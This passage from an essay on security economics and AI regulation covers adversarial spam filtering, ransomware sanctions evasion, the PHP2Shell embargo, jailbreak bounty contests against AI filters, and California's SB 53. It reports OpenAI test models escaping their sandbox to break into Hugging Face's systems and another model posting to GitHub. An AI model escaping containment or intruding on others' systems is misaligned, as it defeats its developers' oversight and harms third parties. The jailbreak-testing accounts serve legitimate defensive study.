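Suppose a chemical warehouse has two doors and one guard, and a thief has time to try only one door. If the guard always stands at the front, a thief who has watched the building goes to the back and always gets in. If the guard tosses a coin each night to choose a door, the thief gets in half the time, even if he knows about the coin. Dritsoula et al. (2017) note that many game-theory studies of security support randomising for this reason. The same logic applies to random inspections of firms. But a lock or a piece of software works the same way every night, so an attacker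 who has studied it keeps the advantage.

### A spam filter and a spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter gives each word a positive or negative score, based on how much more often it appeared in spam than in ordinary mail in past emails. It blocks any email whose total score exceeds a threshold. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam email that gets through. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words, and loses one point for each word added. The best plan is to add the words with the lowest scores first and stop as soon as the email passes.

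Suppose a spam filter's threshold is 1, and an email contains "free" (+3) and "winner" (+2). The email scores 5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds three words that are common in ordinary mail, each scoring −1.5, the score falls to 0.5 and the email gets through. Adding the words takes 3 points off the spammer's payoff, but getting the email through adds 20.

The filter's owner should then work out what disguised spam looks like and block that, because lowering the threshold would block a lot of honest mail. Suppose 150 disguised spam emails and ten honest ones contain the three added words and score just under the threshold. In the researchers' scoring, the owner gains a point for each correct decision, loses a point for each spam email delivered, and loses ten for each honest email blocked. Delivering all 160 emails scores 10 − 150, or −140, while blocking them all scores 150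 − 100, or +50, so the owner should block them. But if the owner lost 100 points for each honest email blocked, blocking them all would score 150 − 1,000, or −850, and it would be better to let the spam through.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the game on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. The table shows how many spam emails the filter missed when it lost ten points for each genuine message it blocked.

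| What the spammer can do | Original filter, original spam | Original filter, altered spam | Adapted filter, altered spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add words, paying per word | 94 | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, paying per letter | 94 | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 94 | 408 | 164 |

Adapting the filter reversed almost all the damage from added words without blocking any honest messages. It reversed much less of the damage from synonyms. These results overstate how well the defense would work, because the researchers assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer was still responding to the old filter.

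When the researchers repeated the word-adding game for many rounds, it never settled. Words the spammer had added stopped looking innocent, so the spammer dropped them. After a round without them, they looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

### Why past attacks are an easy test

The original filter caught 387 of the 481 spam emails, or 80%, but caught none once the spammer added words to evade it. The 80% figure was accurate, but the Lucas critique applies to it because it came from spam whose senders were not trying to beat this filter. If half of all spammers learned to add the right words, the filter would catch about 40% of spam.

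Average scores can also mislead because attackers don't spread themselves evenly across methods. A safeguard that stops 99 out of 100 known methods will score 99% on a test that uses each method once. But after one attacker finds the method that works and tells the others, most attacks will use it.

Records of past attacks also leave out the attacks that nobody noticed. *Adversarial classification* (2018) observes that fraudsters who find that one huge transaction attracts attention may switch to many small ones. If the bank misses these, its records will list them as honest payments, and a system trained on those records will learn to approve more of them.

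### Kerckhoffs's principle

Some defenders respond to attackers who study a safeguard by hiding how it works. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs warned against relying on such secrecy in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), an essay on military codes. He argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. An army cannot keep a cipher's design secret for long when thousands of soldiers use it, and it needs months to replace the design but only minutes to change a key.

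A chemical seller can also test whether its checks would still work if attackers knew about them. A bomb-maker gains little by knowing that the seller telephones each business customer on a number from a public register. But if the seller relies only on a secret list of suspicious street names, that check becomes worthless when the list leaks.

A filter fits the principle less well than a cipher, because it has no short key on which all its security depends. Publishing the word scores would save a spammer a good deal of work, but keeping them secret gives only limited protection. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter and showed that an attacker can efficiently learn enough to defeat some common kinds, including the kind that adds up a score for each word. Secrecy therefore mainly delays attackers. It delays them longer when each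 attempt is expensive or risky, as when a DNA supplier reports suspicious orders to the police, than when they can try thousands of times for free.

If a safeguard is part of a public commitment, keeping it secret also prevents outsiders from telling whether it exists. A reasonable approach would be to publish what outsiders need to judge the promise and withhold details that would mainly save attackers work.

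| Detail | Publish? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the safeguard should prevent, and the threshold | Yes | Outsiders need it to recognise a breach, and attackers can learn much of it from refusals |
| How often the company tests the safeguard, and the overall results | Yes | A company that neglects its promise is easier to catch |
| Exact scores, keywords or alarm settings | Only to an auditor | They shorten the attacker's work and tell the public little |
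| Passwords and keys | No | The whole design depends on them |
| A flaw that nobody has repaired yet | After the repair | Early notice helps attackers more than users |

Anthropic publishes a good deal about what its cybersecurity safeguards block. It lists activities it expected to block in its Fable 5 model, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems), even though security professionals do this work every day. It planned to keep blocking them until it had better ways to give access only to people it could trust. Honest testers can learn from the list what to expect, and an attacker would soon discover the same limits by asking the model.

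By this standard, AI companies that have disclosed nothing about how they protect model weights could say more. A company could confirm that it has a programme to detect insider threats without describing how the programme detects them. If that confirmation alone would help a thief, the programme is probably weak.

### Evil Corp and the cost of a new name

Some safeguards depend on knowing who the attacker is, and the attacker can respond by operating under a different identity. Evil Corp, a Russian criminal group, first became known for Dridex, malicious software that stole banking passwords. In December 2019 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the group, saying it had used Dridex to steal more than $100 million from banks and their customers in over 40 countries. Prosecutors charged the group's alleged leader, Maksim Yakubets, who remained in Russia.

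By then the group had also moved into ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The sanctions generally barred Americans from paying Evil Corp. In October 2020 the Treasury warned that victims, insurers and negotiators could be liable even if they didn't know the recipient was under sanctions.

Evil Corp kept changing the name of its ransomware, but security companies linked the group to new programs, including WastedLocker in 2020 and Hades later that year, partly because the code resembled its earlier work. In June 2022 the security company Mandiant reported that criminals overlapping with Evil Corp had started using LockBit, ransomware that many unrelated groups rented. Victims could not easily tell which group had attacked them. Mandiant thought this helped the criminals avoid the sanctions on Evil Corp and saved them the expense of writing new software.

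The disguise could work even when researchers suspected who was behind an attack. Bloomberg reported that the insurer CNA Financial paid $40 million after an attack in March 2021. Researchers had linked the software used, called Phoenix, to Evil Corp's Hades software. CNA said that the attackers were not under sanctions and that no US agency had confirmed a link between them and anyone under sanctions.

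The sanctions still cost the group money. Britain's National Crime Agency, in a history of Evil Corp published in October 2024, concluded that the sanctions and charges had damaged its brand and made ransoms harder to collect. Members abandoned online accounts and restricted their movements. Victims are more willing to pay a group that has a record of restoring files, and each new name starts without one. Renting LockBit also cost money, because its operators usually kept a fifth of each ransom.

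None of this put Evil Corp out of business. According to the same history, senior member Aleksandr Ryzhenkov used LockBit to try to extort at least $100 million. But governments adapted too. Police took over LockBit's systems in February 2024, and in May the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned its leader, so paying a LockBit ransom also became legally risky.

### The race to patch PHP

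Software companies face the second-mover problem whenever they repair a security flaw. A patch protects the users who install it, but attackers can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw, then exploit it against users who have not installed the patch. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a large fraction of the real harm in cybersecurity comes from flaws that are already public but that only some users have patched.

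Researchers and software companies often agree on an embargo to reduce this harm. They keep the flaw secret while developers write a patch and large users prepare to install it, and then everyone publishes together. An embargo is voluntary and works only if nearly everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet.

A large embargo of this kind ended in October 2026. It covered two flaws in PHP, a programming language used on the servers of about 70% of websites. Under the right conditions, the flaws let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed signs of one flaw in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The security team made decisions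 by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The repair became urgent. Close to 100 vendors joined the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a member of the foundation's board, quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026).

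A group that large will struggle to keep a secret. If each of 100 vendors independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that none will leak is only 37%. With 20 vendors it would be 82%, but far fewer users would have a patch ready on the day of disclosure.

The identifying numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online on 20 October, two days before the planned release. The forum user who broke the news embargo did not know about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Chainguard, a security company in the group, published repaired versions at 07:41 that morning.

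Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said other vendors had confirmed attacks using the flaws. The usual guidelines allow early release in that case. Adermann replied that they had seen only failed attempts. Barnes sides with Adermann because someone is always probing, so failed attempts cannot be enough to end an embargo. Lorenc's better argument is that Chainguard had found the flaw by itself in one evening, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a simple instruction. If attackers could do the same, secrecy was protecting users less than the embargo's members thought. But Chainguard had a head start, because one of the original researchers had told it that something was coming in PHP.

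### What was feared and what happened

Many security experts expected attackers to break into huge numbers of websites within hours. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Japanese banks and airlines also suspended services.

Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, and millions by the next day. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed by then. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the vice-president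 of Germany's cybersecurity agency as saying that it had been "expecting a much faster track of the attackers".

Some attacks worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easy to exploit. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed on 26 October that attackers had exploited the flaws, but *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) found that the feared mass exploitation had apparently not happened. Three days later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, said that a suspected Chinese group had broken into servers affiliated with the US government.

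In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) attributes the small number of break-ins both to the embargo, which largely held, and to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The two explanations are difficult to separate without a similar flaw that nobody kept secret. But the difficulty of the attack better explains why so few attackers broke into the many servers that remained unpatched, since early preparation can have helped only the large hosting companies. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

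Restraint still mattered after the release. The security firm Trail of Bits had built an attack that its chief executive called "production-grade", meaning it worked on ordinary servers under normal conditions. The firm did not publish the code, which gave slower users more time, but only until someone less careful built an equivalent attack.

### Paying people to break an AI safeguard

AI safeguards that developers tested only against known attacks have often failed when attackers adapted to them. Davies reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a team working with most of the leading developers had eventually defeated the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, although the developers' efforts had made this much harder.

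Developers have adapted by attacking their own safeguards before criminals do. They can run automated tests or offer rewards, known as bug bounties, to people who find weaknesses. Anthropic did both in early 2025 for a set of filters designed to stop its Claude model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the automated test, 86% of 10,000 computer-written attacks succeeded against the unprotected model, compared with 4.4% with the filters in place.

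Anthropic then invited the public to try to get past its filters. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a contest with eight levels, each requiring an answer that the filters were supposed to block. In eight days, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different questions.

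The automated test estimated how often a fixed collection of attacks would get through, while the bounty contest showed that motivated people could find a new one within days. A developer can easily repeat an automated test after every change, which makes it good for catching an old weakness that has returned. A bounty contest is better at finding weaknesses that nobody had thought of, but if nobody wins, that may only show that the prize was too small or the time too short.

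In a longer bounty programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for an earlier version of the filters. But that version refused too many harmless questions, so Anthropic made the later one more permissive. As with spam filters, loosening the filters to serve honest users makes it easier for attackers to pass as them.

### Do attackers always win?

Attackers may well defeat any given safeguard eventually, because defenders move first and attackers need only one weakness. But that isn't enough for a criminal who wants money, because the attack must also earn more than it costs.

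Suppose an attack on a newly announced flaw costs a criminal £50,000 to develop and earns £5,000 a day until most users have installed the patch. If patching takes 30 days, the criminal makes £100,000. If it takes seven, the criminal would lose £15,000 and, foreseeing this, doesn't develop the attack. Faster patching can therefore deter an attack that no defender could have blocked.

Making attacks take more work has the same effect. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts had needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Needing seven hours would stop many casual users, though not a determined expert, and it gives the developer longer to notice the attempts and close the account.

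Several layers of defence can be much harder to beat than one if they have different weaknesses. If three checks each stop 80% of attacks independently, only eight attacks in 1,000 get past all of them. If the attacks that fool one check also fool the other two, 200 get through. Filters trained on the same data may share weaknesses, so three may be little better than one. In the attack that Dream described, an extra layer made the intruders' work harder but did not stop them. The PHP flaw let them run commands on a firewall but did not give them full control, so they had to combine it with a second flaw in the Linux operating system.

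Defenders can also make a successful attack less profitable. A company with good backups can restore its files without paying a ransom, but criminals have responded by stealing data and threatening to publish it. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, initially estimated that ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. More victims were refusing to pay, and police disrupted the LockBit ransomware group that year, so better backups can explain only part of the fall.

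AI can make the attack profitable again. If it cut the cost of developing the attack from £50,000 to £10,000, the criminal would make a profit of £25,000 from seven days of exposure, and users would have to install the patch within two days to eliminate that profit. AI can also speed up repair, but someone still has to install the patch on each server, and many organisations do this slowly or not at all.

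Cost also matters less to attackers who are not trying to make money. A state's spies may spend far more to break into one government server than any criminal could earn from it, and a terrorist may need to succeed only once. Delaying and detecting these attackers is more realistic than deterring them.

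## Making voluntary commitments legally binding

A government that doubts whether companies will keep their promises can attach a legal penalty to breaking them. In co-regulation, an industry writes rules and the state backs them with law. In one form, enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own rules and the state punishes it for breaking them.

In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that a government agency make every company write rules to suit its own operations, and send them back if they were too weak. The company's compliance staff would do most of the checking, and breaking an approved rule would be an offence. Braithwaite expected such rules to fit each business better than general ones, but companies might also word them in ways that helped them evade the spirit of the law. The agency's power to reject weak rules offers some protection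 against this. American laws on frontier AI follow much of Braithwaite's design but don't require the government to approve a company's rules.

### Broken promises and smaller ones

Supporters argue that making a commitment legally binding ends hollowing out, in which a company keeps the form of a commitment but drops its substance. Critics reply that companies will weaken the wording of their commitments instead, because a company gains by promising less if the state punishes it for breaking its promises.

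Both sides can be right about the chemical seller that pledged to check orders above 5 kg. Keeping the pledge costs the seller £40,000 a year. If there is no fine, secretly breaking it costs an expected £20,000 a year in lost reputation. Suppose the seller could also raise the threshold to 25 kg. That would cost £25,000 a year, made up of £10,000 to check the few orders above the new threshold and £15,000 from customers who disliked the change.

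| Seller's choice | No law | Fine for breaking its own pledge | Same fine, and the state must approve the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 5 kg pledge | £40,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Break it secretly | £20,000 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Raise the level to 25 kg | £25,000 | £25,000 | Not available |

Without a law, the seller does best by cheating. With a fine, weakening the pledge costs the seller less than breaking it, so the seller keeps the 5 kg pledge only if the state can refuse a higher threshold. The weakened pledge is still better than secret cheating, because the seller now checks the largest orders and customers can see that it ignores the rest. But a regulator who counted only breaches would conclude that the law had worked perfectly, even though the seller checks fewer orders than the 5 kg pledge required.

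Approval requires an agency that knows which level is reasonable, but in frontier AI the companies have much of the expertise. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes California's answer. The state trusts developers to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify their claims. The report recommends that California settle some questions early, including how detailed a developer's framework has to be.

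### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including its thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer must follow the framework and publish a report with each new frontier model. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

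SB 53 specifies the topics a developer's framework must cover, but the developer decides the content. For example, the framework must describe how the developer sets its thresholds, but the developer may set them wherever it likes. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire independent auditors every year to check whether they had followed their own protocols. Legislators removed both requirements. The final law leaves developers more room to describe their approach in general terms, which makes a breach harder to detect.

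New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law. The main difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will monitor compliance and can write detailed rules, which California's agency has no general power to do. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the department and pay for the office.

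The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign it. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still comply with the Act. That chapter covers the most capable models, and its signatories send the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model.

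| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | Department of Financial Services and state attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
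| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both American laws also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, reproduced by Public.Law, explicitly penalises a developer that breaks its own framework. But the $1 million maximum is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum would be €600 million. Amendments cut New York's penalties to a tenth of the original $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The American fines would be small compared with the £200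 million that the developer in the earlier example would lose by pausing for a year. An official finding that it had broken its commitments could harm it more than the fines, by damaging its reputation with customers and investors.

A fine also matters only if somebody discovers the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect employees who report violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

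The state laws may not last in their present form. President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers both laws likely targets. If a court struck down SB 53, developers' frameworks would become purely voluntary again in California.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over whether a developer had broken its own framework under SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated it as "High" in cybersecurity, the first release it had put at that level. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was this capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all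 three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged OpenAI had released the model without special safeguards required by the company's own framework. The framework required these safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

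OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". It had explained in its system card that the safeguards were necessary only if High cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped worldwide rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

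The disagreement is over whether one condition is enough to trigger the safeguards or both are needed. The 2022 chip rule required both of its tests to be met, so Nvidia could escape it by failing either one. OpenAI explained the second condition in a document published with the model, too late for anyone to object before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, did not find the original wording ambiguous and thought OpenAI could have updated its plan beforehand.

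SB 53 would have allowed that update, provided that OpenAI published and justified it within 30 days. If the allegation is right, OpenAI could have avoided the breach by weakening its commitments a week earlier. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

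An ambiguous framework may protect a developer better against a charge of making misleading statements about compliance than against a charge of failing to comply. The law exempts misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. The duty to comply has no such exception, so a court would have to decide what the framework meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, developers would have a reason to write clearly, though some might make clear but narrow promises.

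The case also shows that candour can put a developer at legal risk. OpenAI exposed itself to the allegation by classifying the model as High when it was unsure. A developer that resolved the same doubt in its own favour would have triggered no extra duties. Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic, and a legal penalty adds to it.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there was no public outcome by early December. In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, over OpenAI's Astra models. It said OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This may be the better test of the law, because it is easier to show that a document is missing than to establish what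 a disputed sentence means.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53, California's AI safety law, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. California officials said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

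| Reportable incident | How the July incident compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
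| A model's deception of its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Happened during a test |

Legislators had foreseen this type of danger. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision and models that evade their developer's control. A large developer's framework must also cover models that get around oversight during internal use. The law therefore required OpenAI to plan for such an event. It did not require OpenAI to report one, because the first three kinds of incident all require serious harm.

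The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this expressly covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking ability. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

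New York's law has the same four categories, so its 72-hour deadline would have made no difference. The EU code, by contrast, requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is hurt, though it is less clear how this applies to a model still under test.

OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would need stronger cybersecurity throughout development and would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

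This would cover a repeat of the July incident but not every similar one. KQED reports that another OpenAI model had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. If a model did that without breaking into anyone's systems, the incident would probably fall outside OpenAI's definition, even though the developer would have lost control of the model in much the same way.

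OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the new duties could create a "moat" against smaller rivals, which would find compliance harder to afford. He accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Governor Newsom that start-ups often could not absorb compliance costs. The burden on small companies would depend on whether legislators kept the $500 million revenue threshold for the new duties.

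On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while missing signs that its AI agents had already left the test environment. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from practices he considers risky. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

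The suit shows that a company's promise can have legal force without a special law, because older laws punish businesses for misleading the public. These laws also give a company a reason to make fewer assurances, so that it has fewer to break. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish something on each of its ten topics.

### The EU disinformation code

Online platforms reduced their commitments as the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation was about to gain legal weight. The code began in 2018. A stronger version, published in June 2022, had 34 signatories and 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures. Each signatory chose the measures it considered relevant to its services. Twitter, now X, left in May 2023.

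In February 2025 the European Commission endorsed the Code of Practice on Disinformation as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, effective 1 July. From that date, the independent auditors who review the largest platforms each year had to check whether the platforms kept their commitments under the code. Following the code could also help a platform show that it was reducing the risks from disinformation, as the Act requires.

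Before the change, the platforms submitted new lists of the measures they would accept. Democracy Reporting International, a research group in Berlin, found that the large platforms had signed up to 31% fewer measures than in their 2022 lists. Fact-checking was among the areas they cut. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos, and that it would withdraw from all the code's fact-checking commitments before the code gained legal status.

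The timing fits the claim that legal force makes companies promise less, but other causes were at work. Donald Trump returned to office that month, and Meta had just announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. A separate EU law on political advertising was about to make some of the code's measures less useful. Google had not built fact-checks into its services as the code described, so withdrawing brought its commitments closer to its existing practice. The public lost little existing fact-checking from Google, but it lost a commitment that auditors could soon have tested.

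Leaving the code did not free the platforms from the Act's duties. X, for instance, still has to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. Backing a voluntary code with a binding duty therefore limits how much a company can gain by promising less, if the regulator enforces that duty against companies outside the code.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

A legal minimum can also lead companies to do less than they were already doing voluntarily. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a model of two companies. A general-purpose developer builds an AI model and chooses how safe to make it. A specialist, such as a company that makes medical software, then adapts the AI model and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

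In the simplest version, the general developer brings safety to level *β*₀ and the specialist raises it to *β*₁. If *δ* is the general developer's share of the revenue, and the other constants equal one, their profits are

general developer: *δβ*₁ − *β*₀²

specialist: (1 − *δ*)*β*₁ − (*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

The squared terms are costs, which rise faster as a company does more. Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach a minimum but requires nothing of the general developer.

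| Minimum standard | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| General developer must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

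A minimum of 0.40 lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.40. The general developer now knows that the specialist will reach 0.40 alone, so it can stop spending on safety and still collect half the revenue from a product at 0.40, which leaves it slightly better off. The specialist would like more help, but it complies because that earns it a small profit, while leaving the market would earn it nothing.

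With these numbers, a minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the general developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. Between 0.375 and 0.5, the minimum lowers safety. Above 0.5 it raises safety, although the specialist bears most of the cost. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak minimum for the specialist will lower safety. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the general developer has the larger share.

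Minimum standards for both companies can avoid this. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both profits rise by a third. A promise alone could not achieve this, because once the general developer had done its part, the specialist would make more money by doing less than it had agreed. A legal minimum removes that temptation, so both companies would prefer one. A company might ask for regulation for this reason, which is less cynical than wanting to keep out competitors, although it could have both motives.

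These results assume that customers can see how safe a product is and will pay for safety, but outsiders usually cannot see how safe a frontier model is. They also assume that the specialist can add safety but not remove it, whereas a real company may be able to strip out a model's safeguards. The analysis further assumes that both companies obey the standard, and it leaves out harm to the public. The standard can backfire only if the general developer was already making some voluntary effort that it could withdraw.

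Laufer and colleagues also simulated products that vary in performance as well as safety. In an example with one general developer and three specialists, setting a minimum safety level for only the specialists lowered safety in two of the three fields and in total, while setting one for only the general developer raised safety slightly in all three.

The California and New York laws do not create the situation in which the model predicts backfiring, because they regulate the general developer and exempt companies that only build on other developers' models. The warning applies more to a law that regulates only specific uses, such as medical chatbots, and sets the standard below what those products already achieve. The developer of the underlying model might then leave safety to the companies that build on it.

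### Scrutiny and threats

Law can also make voluntary effort more genuine. The US Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations and took steps to prevent new ones. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examines which of the plants that committed to this self-policing went on to comply better. It covers American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

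Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a company's willingness to behave well but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

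The study does not contradict the backfiring model, because the two deal with different problems. The model is about how much safety companies supply, and it assumes they always obey. Short and Toffel examined whether plants kept their promises. Their evidence comes from real plants, but regulators did not assign scrutiny at random, so closely watched plants may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

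If the findings carry over to AI, SB 53 relies too much on the threat of fines and too little on routine scrutiny, since the plants that kept their commitments tended to be under close scrutiny and no explicit threat. New York's supervisory office comes closer to those conditions, depending on how actively it monitors developers. The comparison is loose because a general fine in a statute may feel less threatening than a regulator's warning to a particular plant. Clean Air Act inspectors also had pollution limits to enforce, whereas an inspector of AI developers would mostly enforce what each developer had written.

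### Voluntary practice as a trial run

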